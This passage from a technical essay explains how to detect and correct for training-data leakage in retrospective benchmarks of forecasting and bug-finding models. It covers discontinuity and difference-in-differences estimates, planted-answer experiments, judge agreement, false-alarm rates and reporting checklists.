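Let *m* be the model's measured error on questions from before the cutoff, *m*₀ the error it would have had with legitimate knowledge only, and *L* the reduction in error due to leakage. Then:

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

After the cutoff, *L* is zero, so the evaluator can measure *m*₀ directly. Before the cutoff, the evaluator knows only *m*, and many combinations of *m*₀ and *L* produce it. Suppose a model's average Brier error is 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it, on questions of equal difficulty. All of these explanations fit:

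| Explanation | Honest error before the cutoff | Gain from recency | Gain from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Some of each | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Recency only | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 |

Scoring more questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely, but it would not show which row is right. Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that, even if leakage never hurts a forecast and never affects questions from after the cutoff, the scores are compatible with any amount of leakage from zero to 1 − *m*, which is 0.88 here. The upper limit is so high because a Brier error can be as large as 1, and the scores cannot rule out a model that forecasts very poorly without leakage but has an excellent memory. An evaluator can narrow the range only with information from outside the test, such as a second model.

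The same argument applies when there is no gap. A model may have an error of 0.20 on both sides of the cutoff because the earlier questions were harder and leakage lowered its error on them from 0.25. The wording of the tasks can also hide a gap. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite LiveCodeBench problems, and the drop in scores after the cutoff disappeared although the underlying problems were the same. The models may have gained less from having seen the original problems because the rewritten ones were harder to recognise. But equal scores before and after the cutoff cannot show that the models gained nothing.

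Two early studies of training cutoffs now look weaker, though not equally so. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models on 16 classification data sets. On data sets older than their training data, the models more often beat the simple strategy of always choosing the most common label. To check whether newer data sets were harder, the researchers looked at models trained specifically for each one and found that accuracy did not fall with the year of release. They warned that comparisons by date detect most contamination but also produce false positives. The claim that they detect most contamination seems too optimistic after Zhang and Stadie's proof, because leakage can be present even when scores are level.

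In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) counted how often each problem from the contest site Codeforces appeared in public GitHub repositories. For problems from before GPT-4's cutoff, the more often a problem appeared, the more of its test cases GPT-4's program passed, even after they adjusted for difficulty. They found no such relationship for later problems. Recency alone does not explain this well, because they compared problems from the same side of the cutoff. But people had less time to copy the newer problems to GitHub, which could also have weakened the relationship for those problems. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor may be involved. Their study is good evidence of contamination, but it does not estimate how many points GPT-4 gained.

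### How much a partial memory is worth

A model does not need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie show this with a simple formula for the Brier score, a forecast's squared error. Let *H* be the honest forecast, *Y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the fraction of the distance from *H* to *Y* that leaked information moves the forecast. The model's actual forecast *P* is then:

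*P* = (1 − *w*)*H* + *wY*

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

*P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*H* − *Y*)

The honest Brier error is *b*₀ = (*H* − *Y*)², so the actual one is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The saving due to leakage is the difference between them:

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose the forecast without leakage is 0.30 and the event happens, so *b*₀ is 0.70², or 0.49. If the model has absorbed half of the leaked information, *w* is 0.5 and the forecast rises to 0.65. The squared error falls to 0.35², or 0.1225. That is a reduction of 0.3675, or 75% of the reduction that perfect recall of the outcome would give. With *w* at 0.3, the reduction would still be 51% of that maximum.

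The improvement also depends on how wrong the honest forecast was. If the honest forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.90, *b*₀ is 0.01, so perfect memory of the outcome improves the score by only 0.01. Suppose a model has fully memorised 20 of 100 outcomes. If its honest forecasts would have given each of those 20 a probability of 0.90, leakage improves the average score by 0.002. If they would have given each a probability of 0.30, the improvement is 0.098. The share of contaminated questions is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the size of the correction.

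Most bug tests are scored as pass or fail, so they need a different formula. If a model would solve a task with probability *p*₀ without leakage, and recalls a working answer with probability *w*, leakage raises its chance of success by *w*(1 − *p*₀). For a task it would otherwise solve 20% of the time, a *w* of 0.5 raises its chance to 60%. This gain of 40 percentage points is only half the possible 80, because the gain is proportional to *w*. The gain is still largest for hard tasks, where *p*₀ is low.

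Neither formula accounts for leaked text that misleads the model, such as an early report that later proved false. An evaluator also cannot apply either formula directly to a real model, because *w* and the honest forecast are both unknown. The two methods below estimate the gain without them.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Economists use regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of a rule that applies only on one side of a threshold. In a retrospective benchmark, the threshold is the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the cutoff, but a model can remember outcomes only from before the cutoff. An abrupt change in the model's error at the cutoff is therefore a sign of leakage.

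Suppose a model's error falls gradually from 0.16 to 0.14 over the six months before the cutoff, jumps to 0.19 immediately after it, and then rises gradually to 0.21. Recency can explain the gradual changes, but not the jump of 0.05. To estimate the jump, an evaluator can fit a trend to each side and compare the two trends at the cutoff. A simpler method is to compare averages over a short period on each side, such as 90 days, but that estimate still includes some of the gradual change.

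The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. If a benchmark began taking bugs from a new project that month, the estimate would also include the difference between projects. The evaluator can check for this by repeating the calculation at dates when no cutoff occurred, where the jump should be close to zero, and by varying the length of the period. The jump is also blurred if the stated cutoff is inaccurate, so the evaluator should try neighbouring months.

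A small jump at the cutoff does not rule out leakage on questions about earlier events. A model's training data may contain little about the last weeks before its cutoff, because people had not yet written much about them or the developer had not collected what they wrote. Some outcomes from just after the cutoff are also nearly certain beforehand, such as an election with a strong favourite. Both effects make scores just before and just after the cutoff more similar.

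The jump also measures leakage only at the cutoff. To correct the score for the whole period before it, the evaluator would have to extend the post-cutoff trend backwards and assume that the error without leakage would have followed it. Zhang and Stadie tried this on LiveCodeBench but rightly reported only the jump. Their correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the shape of the curve and how much data they used.

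### Subtracting a control's change

Difference-in-differences compares the tested model, or target, with a clean control, a second model that cannot have seen any of the answers in the period tested. Both models answer the same questions, and the control's change across the cutoff stands in for the target's honest change:

| Model | Error before the target's cutoff | Error after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
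| Target | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Control | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The control's error rose by 0.03 without any leakage, so the evaluator attributes 0.03 of the target's rise to recency or harder questions and the other 0.05 to leakage. Adding this 0.05 of inflation to the target's measured error on the earlier questions gives a leakage-adjusted error of 0.17. If higher scores are better, the evaluator subtracts the inflation instead. For example, if a bug-finding model scores 70% before its cutoff and 55% after it, while a control scores 50% and 45%, the model's score drops by 10 points more than the control's. The estimated inflation is therefore 10 points, and the adjusted score is 60%.

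The control does not have to be as good as the target. One with errors of 0.27 and 0.30 would give the same answer. But its error must change across the cutoff by as much as the target's would without leakage, which is hard to arrange. An old model is certain to be free of leakage, but it may know so little about the whole period that its error is the same throughout. If its error were 0.28 on both sides of the cutoff, the evaluator would attribute all 0.08 of the target's rise to leakage and overstate the effect of leakage by 0.03.

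Zhang and Stadie showed with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that a careless choice of control can nearly triple the estimated inflation. The estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, though neither is distinguishable from zero.

The best control is usually a model of similar ability, from the same developer or generation, with a slightly earlier cutoff. If the target's cutoff is the end of December 2025, an evaluator might choose a control with an August cutoff and use only questions that resolved between September and April. The short period allows the control to be reasonably current, but the correction then applies only to those months. The evaluator should choose the control before seeing any estimate, because trying several and keeping the one with the most convenient result would bias the estimate.

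One way to check the match is to compare the two models over a later period when both are clean. If the target's advantage shrinks by 0.01 a month in that period, and the average dates of the earlier and later questions are five months apart, the mismatch alone could produce an apparent inflation of 0.05. If the advantage grows, the mismatch could hide real leakage. This check cannot show that the models also matched before the cutoff, when the target's scores may include leakage.

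Other methods need less data but only detect leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that needs no second model and uses the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer. Zhang and Stadie also tried asking each question in several wordings and checking whether the average forecast consistently stopped short of the outcome. On deployed models, the result depended on how they corrected for overconfidence. They don't use this check to adjust scores.

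### Planting the answers

Nobody knows the true inflation for a commercial model, so researchers check their estimates on models into which they have put the answers themselves. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text. One model in each pair also received test questions with their answers, each inserted between 0 and 256 times at random. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the results for the largest pair, averaged over four tests. They subtracted the small difference between the two models on questions that neither had seen:

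| Copies of a question in training | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

These numbers do not transfer directly to other models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect when the rest of the training data was five times larger, and more effect in a larger model. Today's leading models are larger and are trained on more data. They also found that copies appearing only in the first quarter of training had no lasting effect, while copies in the last quarter had a stronger effect than copies spread throughout.

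The gains were mostly limited to the inserted questions. On other questions from the same tests, the models improved little or did worse. But a model trained on differently worded versions of invented biographies could still supply the details when asked. When the biographies were repeated many times and the prompt was only a name, the larger model was more accurate after training on reworded versions than on exact copies. A forecasting model similarly learns an outcome from many news reports, none of which contains the benchmark question.

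It seems to take more copies of a test to raise scores on tasks with longer answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test that requires written solutions. Scores rose with the number of copies and improved sharply at around 100. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and the larger ones gained more from the same number of copies.

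None of these tests has dates, so they cannot show whether an evaluator could separate leakage from recency. Zhang and Stadie therefore made two forecasting models by further training one Qwen3.5 base model in two ways. Both versions received the same 95 million tokens of general text and news-style articles about 988 questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff of April 2026. The articles for one version stated the outcomes, while the researchers removed the outcomes from the articles for the other. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its articles. A separate model checked that a reader could answer the question from the original article but not from the censored one.

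This design gives both models equally recent background knowledge, so the difference between their scores measures leakage alone. Background knowledge did help, since the version without outcomes forecast better than the untrained base model on the topics of the articles. The difference due to leakage was about zero (−0.003) for questions with no articles, about 0.01 after one copy, 0.04 after 16 and 0.063 after 64.

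Leakage helped most where the forecast without it was poor, as the Brier formula predicts. At 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. But the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, because the model used the articles less there. An evaluator who assumed the same *w* for every question would overcorrect the scores on those questions.

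Zhang and Stadie then looked for a jump, as an auditor who did not know about the articles would. The difference between the 90 days before and after the artificial cutoff was 0.052 in the model trained on the outcomes and 0.012 in the other model. They found no jump at a date four months earlier, where there should have been none. The method therefore detected the leakage and dated it correctly.

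But the jump overstated the average gain on the questions with planted articles, which was only 0.024, less than half the jump. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the stated outcomes were "no", which taught the model to lean toward "no". This did little harm on the earlier questions, few of which resolved to "yes", but it made the forecasts after the cutoff worse. The jump therefore included both the gain before the cutoff and the loss after it, and subtracting all of it from the earlier score would have made the model look worse than it was.

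This is a good but narrow test of the method. It used a single base model, and the additional training adjusted only a small set of added weights. The articles were also more concentrated and more alike than real news, which probably exaggerated the lean toward "no".

### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie next looked for jumps in four commercial and open-weight models at the cutoffs their developers had stated. They subtracted the change in two other recent models, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The last column shows roughly how large a jump would have to be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

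| Model | Cutoff | Jump | 95% interval | Detectable jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |

None of the four jumps is distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that the models are free of leakage. In the planted test, even 64 copies of the articles improved forecasts by only 0.063, and the tests of Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 each had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

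The comparison models are also imperfect. Both have cutoffs in January 2026, so their training data may include the same outcomes from before December 2025 as GPT-5.5's. Subtracting their scores would then make the estimate of GPT-5.5's leakage too low. ForecastBench, a live test that collects forecasts before the outcomes are known, provided a cleaner comparison for GPT-5.5. It had kept forecasts by two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, and those forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes.

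Against this baseline, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Allowing for the gradual change in its advantage over the older models reduced the jump to 0.074. With 120 days on each side instead of 90, the jump was 0.061. Jumps at dates without a cutoff were all smaller, but the largest was 0.048, and one of 0.030 at the start of April 2026 was statistically significant. The estimate also relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, compared with 339 from after it.

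The evidence that GPT-5.5's scores change at its cutoff is fairly strong, but how much leakage raised the earlier scores is uncertain. As in the planted test, some of the jump may come from worse forecasts after the cutoff. Subtracting 0.078 from all of GPT-5.5's pre-cutoff scores would be wrong.

In a separate analysis, Zhang and Stadie applied difference-in-differences to Qwen3.5 and four other models, with GPT-5 as the control. All five did better on questions from before July 2025, a gap that could be mistaken for leakage. After the adjustment, no model had a significantly positive estimate of inflation, and MiniMax-M3's gap fell from 0.039 to zero. Two models had significantly negative estimates, which suggests that the control did not match them well. For three of the five, the check over a later period could not exclude a mismatch large enough to hide leakage. Qwen3.5's developer gives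 the model's cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have trained on outcomes from both before and after July 2025. The estimate would not detect leakage that affected both periods equally.

The clearest results come from LiveCodeBench. Zhang and Stadie compared each model's success rates in the 160 days before and after its cutoff, then subtracted the change in models with 2025 cutoffs. Those models may have trained on all the problems, so leakage should not have changed their success rates at the earlier dates. GPT-4o's August 2024 version had a jump of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a jump of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither had a significant jump at the other dates tested. GPT-4o's result hardly changed when the researchers used longer or shorter periods or compared problems of equal difficulty. Claude's fell to 7.9 points in the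 comparison by difficulty and was no longer significant, so it is weaker evidence.

Four newer models did not repeat the pattern. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2 had jumps close to zero, and DeepSeek-V3's was borderline. GPT-5's was −11.9 points, more likely because the comparison models were relatively better at the newer problems for some reason unrelated to leakage than because leakage had made GPT-5 worse at problems it had seen. A similar mismatch in the other direction would have looked like a large leak.

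### How many tasks an estimate needs

Bug tests usually have too few tasks for these methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a jump, an evaluator needs one about 2.8 times as large as its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. For a model that solves about half of its tasks, this gives:

| Tasks on each side of the cutoff | Detectable jump (percentage points) |
|---|---|
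| 50 | 28 |
| 200 | 14 |
| 480 | 9 |

These figures assume independent tasks and no control model. A control model adds random error, but it helps if both models tend to fail on the same tasks. This is why Zhang and Stadie could detect about 9 points on LiveCodeBench with roughly 200 problems on each side. Significant results from samples this small also tend to be overestimates, because a jump that measured lower by chance would not have been significant.

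Simecek and colleagues collected 95 flaws. Even if half of them had become public after a model's cutoff, leakage would have had to add about 29 points before an evaluator could expect to notice it. The real figure would be higher, because the flaws come from only eight projects. A test this small cannot give a useful leakage-adjusted score. Running each task more often would not help much, because the test has too few different flaws.

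## Scoring and reporting the result

Any estimate of leakage starts from a count of successes, so the evaluator has to define success. The definition can change the result as much as leakage does.

### What counts as a rediscovery

A report should count as a rediscovery only if it matches the recorded bug in four respects: where the faulty code is, what is wrong with it, what triggers the fault, and what harm follows. In the invented image library, a developer set the decoder's size limit too high. Suppose an oversized image can therefore crash the program. An evaluator might score four reports on the decoder like this:

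| Report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The decoder probably handles memory unsafely | No match: it gives no specific cause |
| An image without a colour table crashes the decoder | No match: same place and harm, different cause |
| The size limit is too high | Partial: right place and cause, no trigger or harm |
| The size limit is too high, so an oversized image crashes the program | Match |

The second report may describe a real bug, so it belongs with the unresolved findings. The evaluator should decide how to treat partial matches before seeing any results. Simecek and colleagues counted only full matches but kept the partial ones so they could check how much the score depended on this choice.

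Looser rules can give credit for the wrong bug. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a real function with two separate errors of the same type, only one of which is the recorded flaw. A report of the other error would name the right file, function and type of weakness, so many benchmarks would accept it. But a rule that requires a report to follow the same steps of reasoning as the answer key is too strict, because a report would fail for tracing the error backwards from the crash instead of forwards from the cause. *ChainVul* therefore checks that a report cites the essential lines and explains, in any order, where the bad value arises, how it travels and where it does harm.

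### Human and model judges

David and Gervais judged their 54 attempts by hand. Their automatic grader, which looked for keywords, could not reliably distinguish the assigned bug from others in the same file. Simecek and colleagues had 7,600 runs, too many to read, so they used a language model to score them.

Sun and colleagues tested how well a model judges whether a report matches the recorded flaw, by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on 400 reports written by four models. Accepting every report as a match would have agreed with the human verdicts in 35% to 58% of cases, depending on which model wrote the reports. GPT-5.5, given the root cause of each flaw, agreed in 66% to 78%, a large improvement that still leaves between a fifth and a third of its verdicts wrong. Agreement was highest on GPT-5.5's own reports, perhaps because they were clearer or because a model judges its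 own style more accurately.

Using the human verdicts instead did not change the ranking of the four models. This gives some support for using the judge's scores in a leaderboard, but a leakage estimate depends on the size of the differences, which judging errors can shrink. Suppose a judge rejects a quarter of the true matches and accepts a quarter of the false ones. A model that really found 60% of the older bugs and 40% of the newer ones would then score 55% and 45%, which cuts the gap from 20 points to 10. A judge can also create a gap if its training data described the older bugs, because it may then accept vague reports of them more readily.

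With a large test, a reasonable compromise is to let a model judge every report and have people check a sample:

1. Hide from the judge which system wrote a report and when the bug became public.
2. Draw random samples of accepted and rejected reports from each date group.
3. Have people judge the samples without seeing the model's verdicts.
4. Use their verdicts to correct the count.

Suppose the judge accepts 80 of 200 reports. People check 40 of the accepted reports and confirm 36, then check 40 of the rejected ones and find four that should have been accepted. The corrected count is 90% of 80 plus 10% of 120, or 84. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between older and newer bugs, people should judge all the reports.

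### Success over repeated runs

A language model can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gave several models the same task three times, and none produced consistent results. Evaluators therefore often report the chance of finding a bug at least once in *k* runs. If a system ran *n* times on a bug and succeeded *c* times, that chance is:

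1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. A bug found in one of four runs counts as 0.25 when *k* is 1, 0.5 when *k* is 2 and 1 when *k* is 4. The score for each *k* is the average over all bugs.

A model's single-run score does not determine how many bugs it will find over several runs. Suppose two models each find half the bugs per run. A model with an even chance of finding each bug will find about 94% of them at least once in four runs, while a model that always finds the same half will find 50%. Real models fall in between. Simecek and colleagues found that four runs uncovered between 12 and 20 more flaws per model than a single run. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw at all, it did so in only some of the four runs.

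More runs also produce more wrong or unverified reports. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each scan five times and compared the findings with a conventional scanner's. Of 158 findings by Claude that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the models' 161 findings that matched nothing, 80 appeared only once. The researchers work at Snyk, which sells the scanner, and the programs were small, so one should not expect matches to be this stable on harder code. The unmatched findings are more useful because they show how quickly extra runs can lengthen the list someone has to check.

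Agreement within a run may help shorten that list of findings. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical scans of the image library Pillow all agreed on 73.0% of the findings that had several supporting judgments within a run, but on only 15.8% of those that had one. Discarding the less stable findings can mean missing real bugs, however. A typical scan reported only one of five cases the study examined, while the ten scans together reported four.

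The average single-run score is usually better for measuring leakage. If memory raises a model's success on a bug from 50% to 100% per run, the single-run score rises by 50 points. The four-run score rises by only 6, because the model would probably have found the bug in at least one of the four runs anyway. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance and use the same number for every model and date group. Otherwise, they could keep running a model until it succeeds.

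### Attempts, candidates and cost

David and Gervais's figures show how much the cost of finding a bug depends on what one divides by. GPT-5.5 made 18 attempts for $60.87, or about $3.40 each. Five attempts succeeded, so each success cost about $12 with the failures included. Those five covered only two different bugs, so each bug cost about $30. All three figures are correct, but a buyer estimating the cost of a search needs one of the last two, because the price of a single winning attempt leaves out the failures.

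The number of candidates, or possible bugs that a system submits, matters for the same reason. Kimi K2's 21 unsuccessful reports cost only $3.50 in total, which would look like good value in a table that omitted successes. Simecek and colleagues report between three and four distinct findings for each flaw that a model rediscovered, depending on the set-up. They do not call the other findings false alarms, because nobody checked them.

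Cost can also change which system looks best. Four runs of the strongest model found 65 bugs for $128, while twelve runs spread over three cheaper models found 70 for $66. The researchers call their analysis of such combinations exploratory. Anyone who picks the best combination after seeing the results should test it again on new bugs.

### Rare bugs and false alarms

When bugs are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose a project has 1,000 files, of which 10 are faulty. A system finds 68% of the faulty files, the best rate in Simecek and colleagues' test, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean ones. (The 5% is invented, since their test had no clean files.) It reports about 7 faulty files and 50 clean ones, so 12% of its reports are right.

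If *b* is the share of files that are faulty, *r* the share of those that the system finds, and *f* the rate of false alarms on clean files, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same system would have a precision of 93% if half the files were faulty. In the 1,000-file project, finding every faulty file would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 41%. The 68% came from four runs, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm. If each run flagged a random 5% of the clean files, the four together would flag about 19% of them, and precision would fall below 4%.

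Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) showed this effect on real projects in *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction*. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such predictors on commits that either introduced or repaired a security flaw. Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested eight predictors on those commits, then repeated the process with all other commits included. They scored the predictors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On the Linux kernel, where they could run seven of the eight, the average score fell from 0.805 to 0.016. On the video software FFmpeg, it fell from 0.833 to 0.091.

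The study, presented at the software maintenance conference ICSME, split the data by date at the same points in both tests. Time therefore cannot explain the difference in scores, and the result is not evidence about leakage over time. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to class imbalance, since only 922 of the 157,961 Linux test commits introduced a known flaw. Much of the fall comes from the measure itself, because random guessing scores about the share of flawed commits, which was 0.35 in the first Linux test and 0.006 in the second.

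Imbalance in the test data does not fully explain the drop, because the ordinary AUC, which does not depend on how rare the flaws are, also fell, from 0.853 to 0.641. Flawed commits were apparently harder to tell from ordinary commits than from repairs, and two of the predictors did no better than chance after training on the full history. Rebalancing the training data helped little. The study also shows that splitting the data by date does not keep future information out of every feature. Its list of inputs for one predictor, VCCFinder, includes the number of future changes to a file, which nobody could know when the commit arrived.

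The imbalance was even greater when Chakraborty and colleagues tested on whole codebases. Of about 914,000 functions, 1,110 were known to be flawed, and precision fell by up to 95 percentage points.

Precision can also be high. Anthropic gives results for 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview in open-source code, all initially rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms assessed most of them, and 90.6% were valid, though only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. A review had already removed weaker findings, so these figures measure the model and that review together, and they do not show how many flaws the model missed.

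Evaluators should report the rate of false alarms on clean code, so that readers can compare precision between tests and apply the formula to their own projects. They should also say what counts as a false alarm. Sun and colleagues count one only when a model still reports the recorded flaw in the repaired code. This rule avoids penalising a model for finding a different, real bug, but it also ignores any other false reports.

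### An audit of 200 bugs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether leakage raised a model's score on 200 bugs. The fixes for 150 of them became public before the target's training cutoff, and the fixes for the other 50 after its release. The clean control's training ended before any of the fixes appeared. The target runs once on each bug and the control twice, with the control's results averaged:

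| | 150 earlier bugs | 50 later bugs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% (90 found) | 40% (20 found) | 20 points |
| Control | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The target's score drops by 20 points, but the control's drops by 10 without any leakage. The difference-in-differences estimate of the inflation is therefore 10 points, which makes the leakage-adjusted score on the earlier bugs 50%.

To see how uncertain the 10 points are, the evaluator adds up the variances of the four percentages. Each is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share found and *n* the number of bugs. (The control's two runs on a bug count as one here, since they are far from independent.) The sum is:

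0.00160 + 0.00480 + 0.00165 + 0.00455 = 0.0126

The square root is 0.112, or 11.2 points. If all four groups of results are independent, multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 22 points, so the inflation could be anywhere from −12 to 32 points. The target's own drop of 20 points is distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 4 to 36, but the control shows that such a drop need not mean leakage.

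The adjusted score is just as uncertain. The evaluator subtracts the target's drop from its earlier score and then adds back the control's drop, so the earlier score, with its 90 successes, cancels out. The adjusted score is therefore the target's 40% on the later bugs plus the control's 10-point drop, or 50%, with an interval from about 29% to 71%.

An honest summary would be: "The model found 60% of the earlier bugs and 40% of the later ones. We estimate that leakage added 10 points to the earlier score, but the data are consistent with no leakage and with as much as 32 points. The estimate assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have dropped equally." The evaluator cannot claim that the model is free of leakage, or that leakage caused half the drop. The safest figure to quote for the model's ability is 40%, with an interval of 26% to 54%, but it applies only to bugs like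 the 50 later ones.

### Getting a narrower interval

The simplest improvement needs no new data. Both models attempted the same bugs, and they probably tend to succeed on the same easy ones and fail on the same hard ones. If the evaluator subtracts the control's result from the target's for each bug, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance of that difference for one task:

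*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2*ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' success rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, which is zero if the results are independent. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15.

With a correlation of 0.5, pairing narrows the interval in the audit from 22 points to 16. The evaluator could also add tasks, and the later bugs are the ones to add, because there are so few of them:

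| Design | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Original 150 earlier and 50 later bugs | ±22 points |
| 100 more earlier bugs | ±21 points |
| 100 more later bugs | ±16 points |
| Original bugs, paired | ±16 points |
| 100 more later bugs, paired | ±11 points |

Even with the last design, the evaluator could not distinguish an estimated inflation of 10 points from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting inflation of that size, the evaluator would need about 375 bugs on each side with pairing, or 750 without it.

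Kotawala shows that three of five common sample-size formulas and tools give half the required number of tasks if the user multiplies their result for unpaired data by 1 − *ρ*. In one example, they give 515 tasks when the correct number is 1,028.

These intervals also assume that the bugs are independent. If each project supplies five bugs, all on the same side of the cutoff, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the original interval widens from 22 points to about 30. Kotawala found the same problem on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to resolve reliably, and grouping the questions by subject raised this to six. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for such groups by resampling whole groups, and corrects for testing many pairs of models at once.

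### What published papers leave out

Readers often cannot check for these problems because papers omit the necessary details. *Chasing Shadows*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, checked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that affected them.

The most common problem was a failure to identify the exact model, which affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part. None of these papers mentioned the problem. To show why it matters, the researchers used three versions of GPT-4 to repeat a published experiment on detecting hate speech. One version caught 82% of the hateful posts and another only 41%, so a reader who knows only that a study used "GPT-4" cannot tell which result to expect.

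Data leakage was present or likely in 65.2% of the papers. More than half of these cases were only "likely", for instance because the test data had been online before the model's cutoff, so the figure does not show that leakage raised the scores in two-thirds of the papers. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 20% of the test items to a small code model's fine-tuning data, and its F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11. Practice may have improved since 2024, but model names can still cause confusion, as with "Claude Opus 4.7" in David and Gervais's paper.

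Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would show how reviewers checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, how the evaluators checked for leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

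OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro after audits, but Ganhotra points out that it did not publish its verdict on each task. Other evaluators therefore cannot use those verdicts to rescore older models on only the sound tasks. Ganhotra also wants companies to be open about their internal benchmarks, such as one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks.

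The argument for full publication is convincing, but a retrospective benchmark's published answer key can end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators can limit this risk by publishing the dates, exclusions and verdicts for each task and giving the answers only to an outside auditor.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, offers a more general checklist for whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For a retrospective benchmark, a report should contain at least the following:

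| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and settings | Attributing one version's result to another |
| All dates: first public answer, as-of date, cutoff, release, answer key | Treating a task as new when its answer was already public |
| Selection rule and number of exclusions | Choosing tasks because of their outcomes |
| Hints given, including files and the full prompt | Crediting the system with the evaluator's search |
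| Tools, network access and repository history | Mistaking a looked-up answer for a discovery |
| Results for "before", "uncertain" and "after" | Hiding a drop after the cutoff in an average |
| Memory tests, with the rate of lucky guesses | Confusing possible exposure with actual recall |
| Leakage-adjusted score, with its interval and assumption | Mistaking recency or harder tasks for leakage |
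| Negatives: results on clean code | Rewarding a system that flags everything |
| Denominators: tasks, runs, candidates and cost | Presenting the best run as typical |

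## Confirming the result with date-limited models and future outcomes

A leakage-adjusted score may be too uncertain to act on. In the audit of 200 bugs, it could have been anywhere from 29% to 71%. An evaluator who needs a firmer answer can avoid contamination instead of correcting for it, either by using a model trained on nothing from after the as-of date or by testing an ordinary model on cases that have no answer yet and scoring it once the answers are known.

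### Models with a yearly cutoff

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues built an early series of date-limited models in *Time Machine GPT* (2024). They trained each small model only on text from before a given date, to exclude later facts and changes in the language.

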